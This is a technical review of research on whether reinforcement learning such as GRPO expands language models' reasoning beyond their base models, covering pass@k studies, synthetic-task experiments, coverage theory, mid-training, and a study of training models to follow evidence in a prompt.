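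The base model caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Its lead was wider on AIME 2025, which appeared too late to be in the base model's training data. The two models differed little on MATH500 and AMC 2023, where the base model needed only a few attempts, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attribute this to Minerva's physics problems and free-form answers, which differ from the training problems.

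Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read some of the solutions themselves. On GSM8K problems that each model solved in less than 5% of attempts, the base model reasoned soundly at least once on 24 of 25 problems and the trained model on 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that a model could easily guess, the base model did so on five of six and the trained model on four of six. These checks show that a base model can solve hard problems by valid reasoning, but they are too small to show that it solves more of them than the trained model.

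The two groups agree on the ordinary pass@k results, so their main dispute is about what to count as a solution. Guessing can explain some of the base models' lead on AIME, but it explains the code results poorly, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests. The reasoning scores also depend on a fairly small judge, although Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand and combined repeated verdicts in three ways. They studied only one released pair of models and a training run of their own.

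### Longer training and more kinds of task

Another objection is that the RLVR runs in these studies were too short and too narrow. According to Wen and colleagues, the 2025 paper *ProRL* argued that earlier experiments often used a single domain, such as mathematics, and stopped before the model had begun to explore. *ProRL* reported new reasoning patterns after prolonged training, but also some loss of capacity as measured by pass@k.

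In the longer runs by Yue and by Chen and their colleagues, pass@256 fell as training continued, which seems to contradict this. But both groups kept repeating a few thousand mathematics problems, so their results show only that more passes over the same problems can do harm. Neither group tested longer training with new kinds of problem in these runs.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) tested Guru-7B and Guru-32B, two Qwen 2.5 models trained with reinforcement learning on several kinds of reasoning task. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved more problems than its trained version when both were given enough attempts, but the 32B base model never did. On Zebra logic puzzles, training widened the range of problems that both models could solve. The paper suggests that these puzzles are rarer than mathematics and code in pretraining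 data, which would leave more for reinforcement learning to teach. Experiments that control what a model learned earlier can test this explanation more directly.

The result for Guru-32B conflicts with Yue and colleagues' finding that DAPO-32B fell behind its base model on the same AIME problems. Both models came from Qwen2.5-32B and both studies used ordinary pass@k, so different definitions of success can't explain the conflict. But the training data and methods differed, and Guru-32B might also have fallen behind its base model with more attempts. Results on code conflict too. Wen and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on a model called AceReason-Nemotron, which reported higher pass@k on LiveCodeBench for up to 1,024 attempts, whereas Yue and colleagues found no such lasting gain in the coding models they tested. These results don't all fit a general rule that RLVR narrows what a model can solve.

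### Curriculum training with a few solutions from a teacher

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, June 2026) reported large gains at 256 attempts. The researchers trained five models in three rounds. Each round began with 256 attempts at every training problem, to measure its difficulty for the current model. The researchers next fine-tuned the model on 20 to 43 worked solutions from a stronger teacher, for problems that the model solved rarely or not at all. They then ran ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty and started the next round with the improved model.

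The table gives the change in pass@256 relative to each starting model, in percentage points. "Ordinary" is RLVR without the curriculum or the teacher.

| Model | AIME 2024, ordinary | AIME 2024, curriculum | AIME 2025, ordinary | AIME 2025, curriculum | MATH500, ordinary | MATH500, curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +3.3 | +13.3 | 0.0 | +10.0 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −13.3 | +12.2 | 0.0 | +18.9 | −1.7 | +1.7 |
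| Qwen3-8B | +13.3 | +26.7 | +24.4 | +21.1 | +4.7 | +3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | −16.7 | +6.7 | −10.0 | 0.0 | −18.2 | +14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | −3.3 | +3.3 | +3.3 | +6.7 | +6.0 | +7.4 |

On average, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The 9.8-point average weights two 30-problem tests and the 500-problem MATH500 equally. On MATH500 alone, the average gain was 5.5 points, and Llama accounted for more than half of the total gain across models. The effect of ordinary RLVR was small on average but varied widely between models. It improved Qwen3-8B on all three tests and beat the curriculum on two of them.

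The gains don't contradict Yue and colleagues, who had already found that learning from a stronger model's solutions can raise pass@k. Cai and colleagues used very few such solutions, but chose them for the problems that gave GRPO no learning signal. A single teacher solution might make correct answers just common enough for GRPO to sample and reinforce them. The main comparison includes only the starting model, ordinary RLVR and the full curriculum, so it can't separate the effect of the teacher's solutions from that of reinforcement learning.

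Some of the starting scores are also surprisingly low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the model that Wen and colleagues trusted to judge AIME solutions, solved only 15% of MATH500 problems on the first attempt, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older and smaller model, solved 50%. This could be because a length limit cut answers off or because the scoring missed correct answers. If so, part of the improvement may come from the model learning to finish its answers in the expected form.

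In this study, "unsolved" means only that 256 attempts failed. A model with a 1.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail all 256 about 5% of the time. Reinforcement learning may therefore have only raised a low success rate on some problems that the base model seemed unable to solve.

### A better SFT score before a worse final model

If reinforcement learning mostly turns occasional successes into reliable ones, a starting checkpoint's one-attempt score should be a poor guide to the final score. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training hundreds of models, using more than a million GPU-hours. The experiments varied the amount of SFT data, number of epochs and choice of examples, then applied GRPO on mathematics problems. The final score was the average one-attempt accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

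SFT scores were only loosely related to final scores. In one set of experiments with Llama 3 8B, the SFT score explained 43% of the variation in the final score. With Mistral NeMo 12B, repeating the same SFT data for up to four epochs kept raising the SFT score, but the final score stopped improving after two. Training on the shortest example solutions produced quick gains during SFT but a worse model after GRPO than training on a random selection.

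The most extreme result was for Qwen3-4B. More epochs of SFT raised its score well above the base model's, but after GRPO it scored lower than the base model did when trained directly with GRPO. A developer who chose the checkpoint with the best SFT score would have ended up with a worse model.

Kang and colleagues looked for better predictors. One was the loss on SFT examples held back from training, which rises when a model starts to memorise its training data. Another was the checkpoint's pass@64. The table shows how well each measure predicted the order of the final scores, using a rank correlation in which 1 is a perfect match. The researchers did not use held-out loss to compare different selections of examples, because each selection would need its own held-out set.

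| What varied in SFT | Model | SFT pass@1 | Held-out loss | SFT pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data and epochs | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Amount of data and epochs | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

Pass@64 was a better predictor than pass@1 in every comparison. The two measures can disagree, as they do for the two models in the earlier example. The model with a 2% chance on every problem would have a pass@64 of 73%, while the model that reliably solves half of the problems would have 50%, despite its far better pass@1. Judged by pass@64, the first model would be the better starting point for further reinforcement learning.

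The SFT score therefore doesn't show the ceiling for reinforcement learning, if there is one. Pass@64 is more informative because it measures how many problems the model sometimes answers correctly, which gives GRPO right answers to reinforce. It predicts which checkpoint will score highest after GRPO, but not the maximum that any checkpoint can reach. It also may not work for every model family. Kang and colleagues left Qwen3 out of these correlations because its checkpoints scored nearly the same after GRPO, whatever SFT they had received.

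## Synthetic tasks and early checkpoints: when reinforcement learning adds ability

Tests of released models can't settle whether reinforcement learning adds ability, because outsiders don't know exactly what was in those models' earlier training data. If a base model solves a competition problem once in 256 attempts, it may have worked out the answer or reproduced a published solution from that data.

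Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for memorization by giving models only the first 60% of each MATH500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a test newer than both models, neither completed any problems.

Memory can also distort conclusions about training. When Wu and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, its MATH500 score rose, but on freshly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced a steady gain. Memory is unlikely to explain every result, though. Yue and colleagues found a Qwen base model overtaking its trained version on Minerva, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only one of that benchmark's 272 problems from memory.

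### Word problems with a known number of steps

Researchers who pretrain their own model know what its training data contains. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on computer-generated word problems. Their program builds a graph of which quantities depend on which others, then adds numbers and turns the graph into a story about zoo animals, schools or a film festival. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty.

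One problem is to find how many public high schools Evervale City has. Westhaven City has 3 public high schools, 3 elementary schools and 2 medical schools, or 8 schools in all. Brightford has 8 medical schools, the same as Westhaven's total, and Evervale has twice as many medical schools as Brightford, or 16. Evervale has 2 more elementary schools than public high schools, and 22 schools in all. If it has x public high schools, then x + (x + 2) + 16 = 22, so x is 2.

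The researchers pretrained the model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then ran GRPO on about 200,000 problems from one of four difficulty ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. A test solution counted as correct only if every step and the final answer were right, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

| Operations in the test problems | Base model's pass@128 | Effect of GRPO on pass@128 |
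|---|---|---|
| 2–10 | close to 100% | no gain from any training range |
| 11–14 | above zero | gain after training on 11–14 operations |
| 15–20 | close to zero | gain after training on 11–14 operations |

The largest gain was 42 points. Training on problems with 11–14 operations also helped the model solve longer problems than any it had trained on. When the training problems had 7–10 or 17–20 operations, the reward levelled off early. For the hardest problems, every answer in most groups was probably wrong, which gives GRPO no signal.

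Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning adds ability only when pretraining has left room for improvement and the training problems lie at the model's "edge of competence", where it usually fails but sometimes succeeds.

The need for room for improvement comes partly from the metric. On problems with 2–10 operations, pass@128 was already saturated and could hardly rise, although one-attempt accuracy did.

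Zhang and colleagues suggest that Yue and colleagues found no gain because pretraining had already covered the mathematics and coding tasks they tested. But Omni-MATH left plenty of room for improvement, so the difficulty of the training problems may better explain the result.

### What pretraining has to supply

Zhang and colleagues also varied the pretraining data while keeping the GRPO problems at 11–14 operations. GRPO helped most when about 20% of the pretraining problems came from the upper end of the 2–10 operation range, raising pass@128 on problems with 15–20 operations by more than 22 points. When hard problems made up a larger share of the pretraining data, GRPO added less, but the final model was better. A large gain from reinforcement learning can therefore mean that pretraining left something out.

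In another experiment, the model's pretraining included problems of up to 20 operations in one kind of story but only two-operation problems in a second kind. GRPO training then used both kinds equally. When the second kind made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, the model did not learn to solve longer problems of that kind. With 1%, it learned to solve even those with 20 operations.

One percent here is about 100 million tokens. Real pretraining data may contain far less about a rare subject relative to what a model needs to learn, so 1% isn't a general threshold. The more useful finding is that the model needed only the simplest examples in the new setting, because it could reuse longer chains of reasoning from the familiar one.

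### Mastering the steps without finding a solution

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) distinguishes two abilities a model may have before reinforcement learning. *Full-solution support* is how readily the model produces a complete correct solution within a practical number of attempts. *Primitive coverage* is how well it carries out each required step when the prompt names the operation and supplies the intermediate result. The least reliable step determines the coverage score.

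These measures define three regimes. If coverage and support are both high, reinforcement learning can *amplify* solutions that the model already finds. If coverage is high but support is low, the task is *composition-limited*, meaning the model knows the steps but rarely combines them correctly. If both are low, the task is *acquisition-limited*, and the model probably needs to learn a missing step first.

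Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134, because 8 + 3 = 11. Applying G first gives 78213 and then 82137. Each problem requires two to four operations, including at least one F and one G, and a program checks every intermediate string.

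A model trained only on F is acquisition-limited because it can't perform G. One trained on F and G separately is composition-limited. Training it on mixed sequences gives it some complete solutions and moves it towards amplification. Qu prepared three small models in these ways and applied the same GRPO procedure to each. The table gives their one-attempt accuracy (%) on 150 new problems before and after GRPO. The post-GRPO scores are averages over three seeds.

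| Training before GRPO | Accuracy on G alone | Qwen3 1.7B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 100 mixed sequences | 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 mixed sequences | 0–1 | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| F and G separately | 100 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 mixed sequences | 100 | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
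| F and G, then 300 mixed sequences | 100 | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

After learning F and G separately, both Qwen models performed each operation almost perfectly. But neither produced a complete solution in 9,600 attempts at the new problems, and both still scored zero after GRPO. Qu argues that GRPO had nothing to reward because training never sampled a complete solution. A hundred mixed examples were enough to change that.

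Gemma improved from the same apparent starting point. Qu later found that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once when given 64 attempts at each. That could be as few as 6 successes in 128,000 attempts. At that rate, 9,600 attempts on new problems would contain no success about 64% of the time. A model that scores zero on a test can therefore still succeed often enough for GRPO to learn from its rare successes.

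The results are better evidence that full-solution support matters than that primitive coverage does. The models trained on F and then on 300 mixed sequences almost always failed to perform G alone, but they used it correctly in some complete solutions and improved under GRPO. Testing G alone therefore missed a skill the models could use within a full solution. Qu accepts that the experiments don't show that primitive coverage predicts anything beyond what full-solution support already predicts.

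### Learning shortcuts from easier problems

A model can also learn to solve hard problems without sampling solutions to them, if easier problems teach it a method that carries over. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small model on an artificial system of rewriting rules. If a rule expands b into dff, the model can also contract dff back into b. Each test problem is a string that the model must contract to a single symbol within 256 tokens.

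On harder problems, applying one rule at a time takes more tokens than the limit allows, so the model needs shortcuts. For example, if ae contracts to c and bc contracts to a, it can contract bae directly to a. Pretraining contained only single-rule steps. In the GRPO stage, 60% of the problems fitted within the limit, and the rest exceeded it by one or two steps.

The base model solved none of the 32 test problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After GRPO, the model could solve problems of this difficulty within 16 attempts. GRPO had taught it a shorter procedure for a task whose basic rules it already knew. Because every rule of the task is known, Abdulsalam and colleagues could check that many of the model's shortcuts were valid combinations of rules. The base model failed partly because of the token limit, and with more space it might have solved some of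 the problems step by step.

The study also compared GRPO with RFT, which trains the model to imitate its own successful answers. RFT improved faster at first, then levelled off while GRPO kept improving. If the comparison had stopped where the curves crossed, the two methods would have looked equal, even though they had not reached a shared ceiling.

Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute the difference to how the methods treat invalid steps. The reward checked only the format and the final symbol, so an answer with an invalid step could still pass. RFT copies the whole answer, including that step. GRPO also learns from failed answers to the same problem, so it discourages steps that appear more often in failures than in successes.

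Pretraining still mattered. GRPO reliably developed shortcuts when contractions appeared in chains in the pretraining data, but not when they appeared mostly as isolated events. A control model pretrained on about as many contractions but fewer chains developed far fewer shortcuts, so the arrangement of the pretraining examples mattered as well as their number.

### Reinforcement learning before pretraining ends

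Reinforcement learning usually follows SFT, which also makes their effects hard to separate. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saving checkpoints along the way. They then trained each checkpoint on mathematics problems with GRPO alone, SFT alone, or SFT followed by GRPO.

After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, direct GRPO raised one-attempt accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%, but this was with a favourable seed. With another seed, the training reward was nearly identical, but the model improved little on GSM8K. Success depended on the seed until about 10 billion tokens. From then on, direct GRPO did about as well as SFT followed by GRPO, even though the model never saw a worked solution during GRPO.

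Direct GRPO raised both pass@32 and one-attempt accuracy. When SFT came first, as is standard, it raised pass@32 substantially, and GRPO then lowered it slightly. Bansal and colleagues conclude that applying GRPO directly expands what a model can solve, and that SFT causes the narrowing that other researchers attribute to reinforcement learning.

That contrast depends on the starting point. Measured from the original checkpoint, both routes raised pass@32, and on GSM8K they ended at similar levels. GRPO looks less useful after SFT partly because SFT has already produced much of the gain. This explanation doesn't fit all of Yue and colleagues' results, since their Qwen base models lost pass@k under GRPO without a separate SFT stage. Qwen's pretraining may have included enough worked solutions to have a similar effect, but outsiders can't check. Yue and colleagues also allowed many more than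 32 attempts, and a base model might overtake its trained version only with that many attempts.

The amount of SFT data changed the ranking too. The main comparison used one worked solution per problem. With all the available solutions, about 23 per problem, SFT alone had the best pass@8 and pass@32 on GSM8K, while SFT followed by GRPO had the best one-attempt score. But SFT lowered scores on six general benchmarks by 4 to 8 points on average, whereas direct GRPO left them almost unchanged.

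On the harder MATH problems, direct GRPO trailed the standard order throughout pretraining. A 4-billion-parameter model scored higher than the 1-billion-parameter model but gained no more from GRPO. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy text to the smaller model's pretraining considerably increased its gain from GRPO and narrowed the gap with the standard order. Some of that text consisted of solutions to MATH-style problems, so the model had already received some of the training that SFT would normally provide.

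Reinforcement learning can also add little unless SFT comes first. *Player-1* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to play games. Over 100 steps of reinforcement learning, its success rate in Minecraft rose from 12.7% to 16.7% without SFT and from 17.7% to 51.7% with it. The starting scores were only 5 points apart, so one-attempt success was again a poor predictor of how much a model would gain.

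### The theory of coverage

*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why a model's average pretraining loss does not fully predict its later success. The paper analyses Best-of-N, a procedure that samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. If the reward only marks answers right or wrong, the success rate of Best-of-N is pass@N.

Let π_D be the distribution of answers in the pretraining data and π̂ the trained model. The *coverage profile* is

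$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi_D\,\|\,\hat{\pi})=\Pr_{x,\,y\sim\pi_D}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\hat{\pi}(y\mid x)}\geq N\right]$$

This is the share of answers, drawn from the data distribution, that the model makes at least N times less likely than the data do. Despite the name, a lower value is better. An answer with a probability of 20% in the data and 0.1% under the model is 200 times less likely under the model, so it counts as missed when N is 100 but not when N is 1,000.

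Pretraining loss is instead the average logarithm of this ratio, which is the KL divergence, plus a constant that depends only on the data. Suppose one model matches the data on 99% of answers but makes the remaining 1% practically impossible, with a log-ratio of 500, so its KL divergence is about 5. Another model makes every answer 121 times less likely than the data do, so its log-ratio is always about 4.8, and so is its KL divergence. The second model has the lower loss, but at N = 100 it misses every answer, while the first misses only 1%.

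The main theorem concerns the model that best fits n training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\hat{\pi})\lesssim\frac{1}{\log N}\inf_{\varepsilon>0}\left\{\frac{\log\mathcal{N}(\varepsilon)}{n}+\varepsilon\right\}+\frac{\log\mathcal{N}(c\log N)+\log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

Here 𝒩(ε) measures how rich the set of possible models is. It is the number of representatives needed for every model in the set to lie within ε of one of them in log-probability. The term c is a fixed constant, "inf" means the smallest value over all ε, and ≲ hides a constant factor. Coverage improves with more data and with larger N. The bound doesn't depend explicitly on answer length, whereas the KL divergence of a whole answer can grow in proportion to its length. Next-token prediction can therefore produce good coverage even when the KL divergence over long answers remains large.

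The proof assumes that some model in the set matches the data distribution exactly. Chen and colleagues also assume, to connect the result to a later task, that the data contain good answers to that task with some minimum probability and that the prompts come from the same distribution. Real pretraining meets these conditions only roughly. In an experiment on paths through graphs, the KL divergence kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss was not always the best for Best-of-N.

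They prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N, but the proof does not extend to reinforcement learning. Best-of-N leaves the model unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning can use success on one problem to improve on another, as it did in the rewriting experiment. A model's coverage before training therefore limits what repeated sampling can find, but it has not been proven to limit what reinforcement learning can achieve.

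### Mid-training and larger models

If the base model rarely produces good answers, developers can train it on more examples before reinforcement learning. Mid-training does this by continuing next-token prediction on a narrower, better selection of text. Zhang and colleagues compared it with GRPO using equal compute, with mid-training mostly on problems with 11–14 operations. On problems with 15–20 operations, combining the two beat GRPO alone by 10.8 points. With more compute, however, GRPO alone had the best pass@128 on these problems, so in this setting mid-training helped mainly when compute was limited.

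Mid-training mattered more in larger models trained on ordinary text. *PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) mid-trained seven base models with 3 to 24 billion parameters on about 27 billion tokens. Mid-training followed by reinforcement learning raised the average on six mathematics, code and science benchmarks from under 12% to between 29% and 42%. Reinforcement learning alone was much less effective on most of the models and left AIME scores near zero. The comparison did not control for the amount of training, and the mid-trained models had received much more.

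The choice of data mattered more in mid-training than in reinforcement learning. Scores on the science test GPQA-Diamond rose by 17 to 28 points during reinforcement learning when the mid-training mixture included science data. Using a different mixture of reinforcement learning problems changed results by less than 2 points.

Mid-training can also improve benchmark scores without raising the training reward much. *MidTool* (2026) trained models to use software tools. Models with and without mid-training reached similar rewards during reinforcement learning, but the mid-trained ones scored higher on three outside benchmarks. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports an average pass@64 of 48.1% on mathematics benchmarks after mid-training and reinforcement learning, compared with 44.2% after reinforcement learning alone.

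There is also some evidence that the shortcuts carry over. Abdulsalam and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits one gate at a time, then trained it with GRPO. Within 16 attempts, the trained model solved 57 of 160 circuits that were too long for the one-gate method, while the starting checkpoint rarely solved any within 1,024 attempts. The trained model also correctly applied a shortcut that training had never demonstrated or required, in 7 of 9 test circuits. But the gate names were invented and the token limit was artificial, so the task is far from an ordinary mathematics problem.

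The exact thresholds are unlikely to carry over to real problems, which don't come with a count of operations and whose solutions people can break into steps in different ways. Developers can still estimate which problems lie at the edge of a model's ability by sampling many answers to each training problem and keeping the problems that the model solves only occasionally. Cai and colleagues did something similar in their curriculum.

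## Nine training recipes tested on following the evidence in a prompt

A model that can answer a question from a document sometimes answers from memory instead, even when the document gives a different answer. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the prompt states that the capital of France is London, then asks for the capital of France. A model that follows the prompt answers London, and one that relies on memory answers Paris. Following the prompt helps when the model's memory is out of date and hurts when the prompt contains misinformation.

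Researchers use the term *context grounding* for following the evidence in a prompt. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct model with nine recipes and measured how each recipe changed the model.

### The questions and the recipes

They tested the starting checkpoint on 4,000 items from CounterFact, a dataset of facts with false alternatives, and kept the 1,089 that it answered correctly from memory. They used this same set for every recipe trained from that checkpoint, so no recipe could improve its score by forgetting facts and thereby changing which questions counted. They then put a false statement before each question and checked whether the model's answer contained the prompt's answer or the remembered one. The *update rate* is the share of answers that followed the prompt, out of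 all those that followed either the prompt or memory.

Four of the five GRPO recipes used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several passages. All four rewarded the right answer. One also rewarded citing the right passages, and another also rewarded context use, measured by how much more probable an answer became when the model could see the passages. The fifth recipe trained on conflicts and rewarded the answer given in the prompt.

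The three SFT recipes differed in how many conflicts their data contained. DPO used 4,500 pairs from ConFiQA, a test that Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Context-DPO*. In one ConFiQA example, altered passages describe the English footballer Bobby Moore as American and Željko Komšić as president of the United States. The question is who heads the country Moore is a citizen of. The preferred answer is Komšić, as in the passages, and the rejected answer is Charles III.

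The table gives update rates in percent and changes in percentage points. Gupta and Gupta repeated six of the recipes with four seeds.

| Recipe | Update rate | Change, main run | Average change, four seeds (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 55.8 | – | – |
| GRPO, right answer | 56.9 | +1.1 | +0.6 (0.0 to 1.2) |
| GRPO, prompt stresses evidence | 59.5 | +3.6 | +1.7 (−0.8 to 4.1) |
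| GRPO, reward for citations | 56.3 | +0.4 | – |
| GRPO, reward for context use | 57.7 | +1.8 | – |
| GRPO on conflicts | 56.6 | +0.8 | – |
| SFT without conflicts | 58.3 | +2.5 | not reported |
| SFT, mixture with some conflicts | 60.2 | +4.4 | +4.7 (4.1 to 5.4) |
| SFT, 78% conflicts | 62.0 | +6.2 | +6.3 |
| DPO | 64.6 | +8.7 | +9.2 (8.4 to 9.9) |

Gupta and Gupta compared each trained model with the starting checkpoint using McNemar's test, which uses only the questions on which the two models behave differently. If a recipe has no effect, changes in either direction should be equally likely. If behaviour changes on 30 questions and 25 of those changes are towards the prompt's answer, the *p*-value is 0.0003.

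The GRPO recipe with a prompt that stresses evidence shows why a paired test on one run isn't enough. Its main run gained 3.6 points, which was significant after correction for five GRPO comparisons (p = 0.035). Over four seeds, the average gain was 1.7 points, and the interval included zero.

The version of GRPO that rewarded right answers did improve them, raising the HotpotQA score, which measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct one, from 44.2 to 56.3. DPO left this score at 44.4, so GRPO ranks above DPO on HotpotQA but below it on grounding. A ceiling on the grounding score can't explain GRPO's small gains there, because SFT and DPO raised the same checkpoint's score more on the same questions.

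### Testing for equivalence

Gupta and Gupta used an *equivalence test* to find out whether GRPO's effect on grounding was negligible. This consists of two one-sided tests, one for whether the data rule out a gain as large as a chosen margin and one for whether they rule out a loss that large. Researchers can call the effect negligible, relative to that margin, only if the data rule out both.

The margin was 4.4 points, which is how much SFT on conflicts beat SFT without them. The GRPO recipe that stresses evidence gained 1.7 points on average, 2.7 below the margin. The standard error across the four seeds is about 0.77, so the gap is 3.5 standard errors and the *p*-value is 0.02. The *p*-value for the right-answer recipe is 0.0001.

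The margin is generous, at almost half of DPO's gain, and a true GRPO gain of 3 points would count as negligible. Gupta and Gupta also took the margin from their own results instead of fixing it in advance. For the right-answer recipe, the interval in the table supports a much tighter limit of about 1.2 points. The tests treat the 1,089 questions as fixed, so they measure variation between training runs, not the effect of choosing different questions. The other three GRPO recipes had only one run each and no equivalence test.

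### Larger gains on DPO's own kind of data

On ConFiQA, the source of its training pairs, DPO raised the update rate from 58.6% to 96.4%. Gupta and Gupta repeated this comparison with larger Qwen models, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3.5-mini. Across all five models, rates started between 36% and 59% and rose by 36 to 60 points, ending between 94% and 98%. FaithEval, a multiple-choice test with false passages, differs more from DPO's training data, and the 1.5B model gained only 3.2 points on it.

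The ConFiQA results also don't establish that DPO is far better than SFT. The SFT mixture reached 90.4% on ConFiQA without training on it, although this figure comes from only 52 questions on which the model followed either source.

The size of the gains depends on how answers are scored. The scoring program looks for the words of each candidate answer, but a model may mention an answer without endorsing it. Gupta and Gupta also had an LLM judge grade some of the outputs, and it agreed only moderately with the program. One of them labelled a sample by hand, and the judge matched those labels more often than the program did. Under the judge's grading, DPO raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 46% to 70% on ConFiQA and from 45% to 61% on CounterFact. Only the word-matching program scored the SFT and GRPO outputs.

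### The same attention heads before and after training

Gupta and Gupta then examined whether training had built something new inside the models. The 1.5B model has 336 *attention heads*, the parts of each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The researchers switched off one head at a time and measured how much this weakened the model's preference for the prompt's answer over the remembered one. They listed the eight heads with the largest effect in the starting checkpoint and did the same for each of the six recipes they had repeated.

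Every new list shared seven or eight heads with the original, while two unrelated lists would share about 0.2 on average. The list of heads that mattered most for recalling facts without a prompt was entirely different. Switching off all eight conflict heads reversed the model's preference on 84% of the conflict questions but on fewer than 1% of the recall questions.

The overlap shows that the trained models still use the same heads, but the gains may not come from them. Models trained from one checkpoint might keep the same list of heads even if something else caused the improvement. Four of the six recipes gained less than 5 points, so their models may not have changed enough for the list to differ.

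### Subtracting and adding a direction

A more direct test is to alter the model's activations and see whether its answers change, which Sinha and colleagues had not done with their probes. Gupta and Gupta calculated a *grounding direction* from the starting checkpoint before any training:

$$d=\mathrm{mean}(h\mid\text{prompt's answer})-\mathrm{mean}(h\mid\text{remembered answer})$$

Here h is the list of activations for the last token at layer 21 of 28. The first mean covers questions where the model followed the prompt, and the second covers questions where it followed memory. During generation, the researchers replaced h with h + αd, where α sets the strength. A positive α should push the model towards the prompt's answer, and a negative α towards the remembered one.

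They first subtracted the direction from trained models. As a control, they did the same with random directions of equal length. The table shows the percentage of known ConFiQA questions on which the model gave only the prompt's answer.

| Trained model | Random direction subtracted | Grounding direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on conflicts, Qwen 1.5B | 67.2 | 26.7 |
| DPO, Qwen 1.5B | 70.1 | 42.5 |
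| DPO, Qwen 3B | 65.5 | 49.3 |
| DPO, Qwen 7B | 70.1 | 52.6 |
| DPO, Llama 3.2 3B | 79.2 | 59.5 |

The trained models clearly depend on this direction when they follow a prompt. But at 1.5B, subtracting it lowered scores by more than training had raised them, to below the 46.7% that the starting checkpoint scored on its own set of known questions. The subtracted vector was also large, about half the length of a typical activation. Subtracting it might reduce prompt-following just as much in the starting checkpoint, and the main comparison doesn't include that control. Some of the drop came from less decisive answers. After the subtraction, the 1.5B DPO model followed neither source clearly on 41% of questions, compared with 27% for the random direction.

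Adding the direction to the starting checkpoint is stronger evidence, because it tests whether the untrained model can already produce the behaviour. On 137 questions, the share of prompt answers rose from 46.7% to 56.9%, while DPO reached 75.9%. The recovered share of DPO's gain is

$$\frac{56.9-46.7}{75.9-46.7}\approx 35\%$$

This is 14 of the 40 questions that DPO gained. No question moved the other way, and random directions had almost no effect. A stronger push recovered 40%, but it changed the model's next-token probabilities by more than the researchers' limit for side effects. At the setting that recovered 35%, the MMLU score fell from 42.3% to 40.0% on 1,000 questions. That drop is within the noise, but the true loss could still be several points.

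Rewording the prompt alone worked almost as well. When the passage appeared as something "Bob said" and the question asked for the answer in Bob's opinion, the starting checkpoint followed the prompt 55.5% of the time.

The direction also stayed nearly the same while DPO changed the model's behaviour. On a 500-question ConFiQA test, the update rate rose from 57.7% to 93.2% in the first fifth of training. The direction recalculated at each saved checkpoint had a cosine similarity of at least 0.968 with the original, where 1 means identical.

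Training can therefore change a model's behaviour and benchmark score a lot, even if it relies mainly on mechanisms the model learned earlier. DPO raised the 3B model's ConFiQA rate from 36% to 96%, yet the model's eight most important heads stayed the same.

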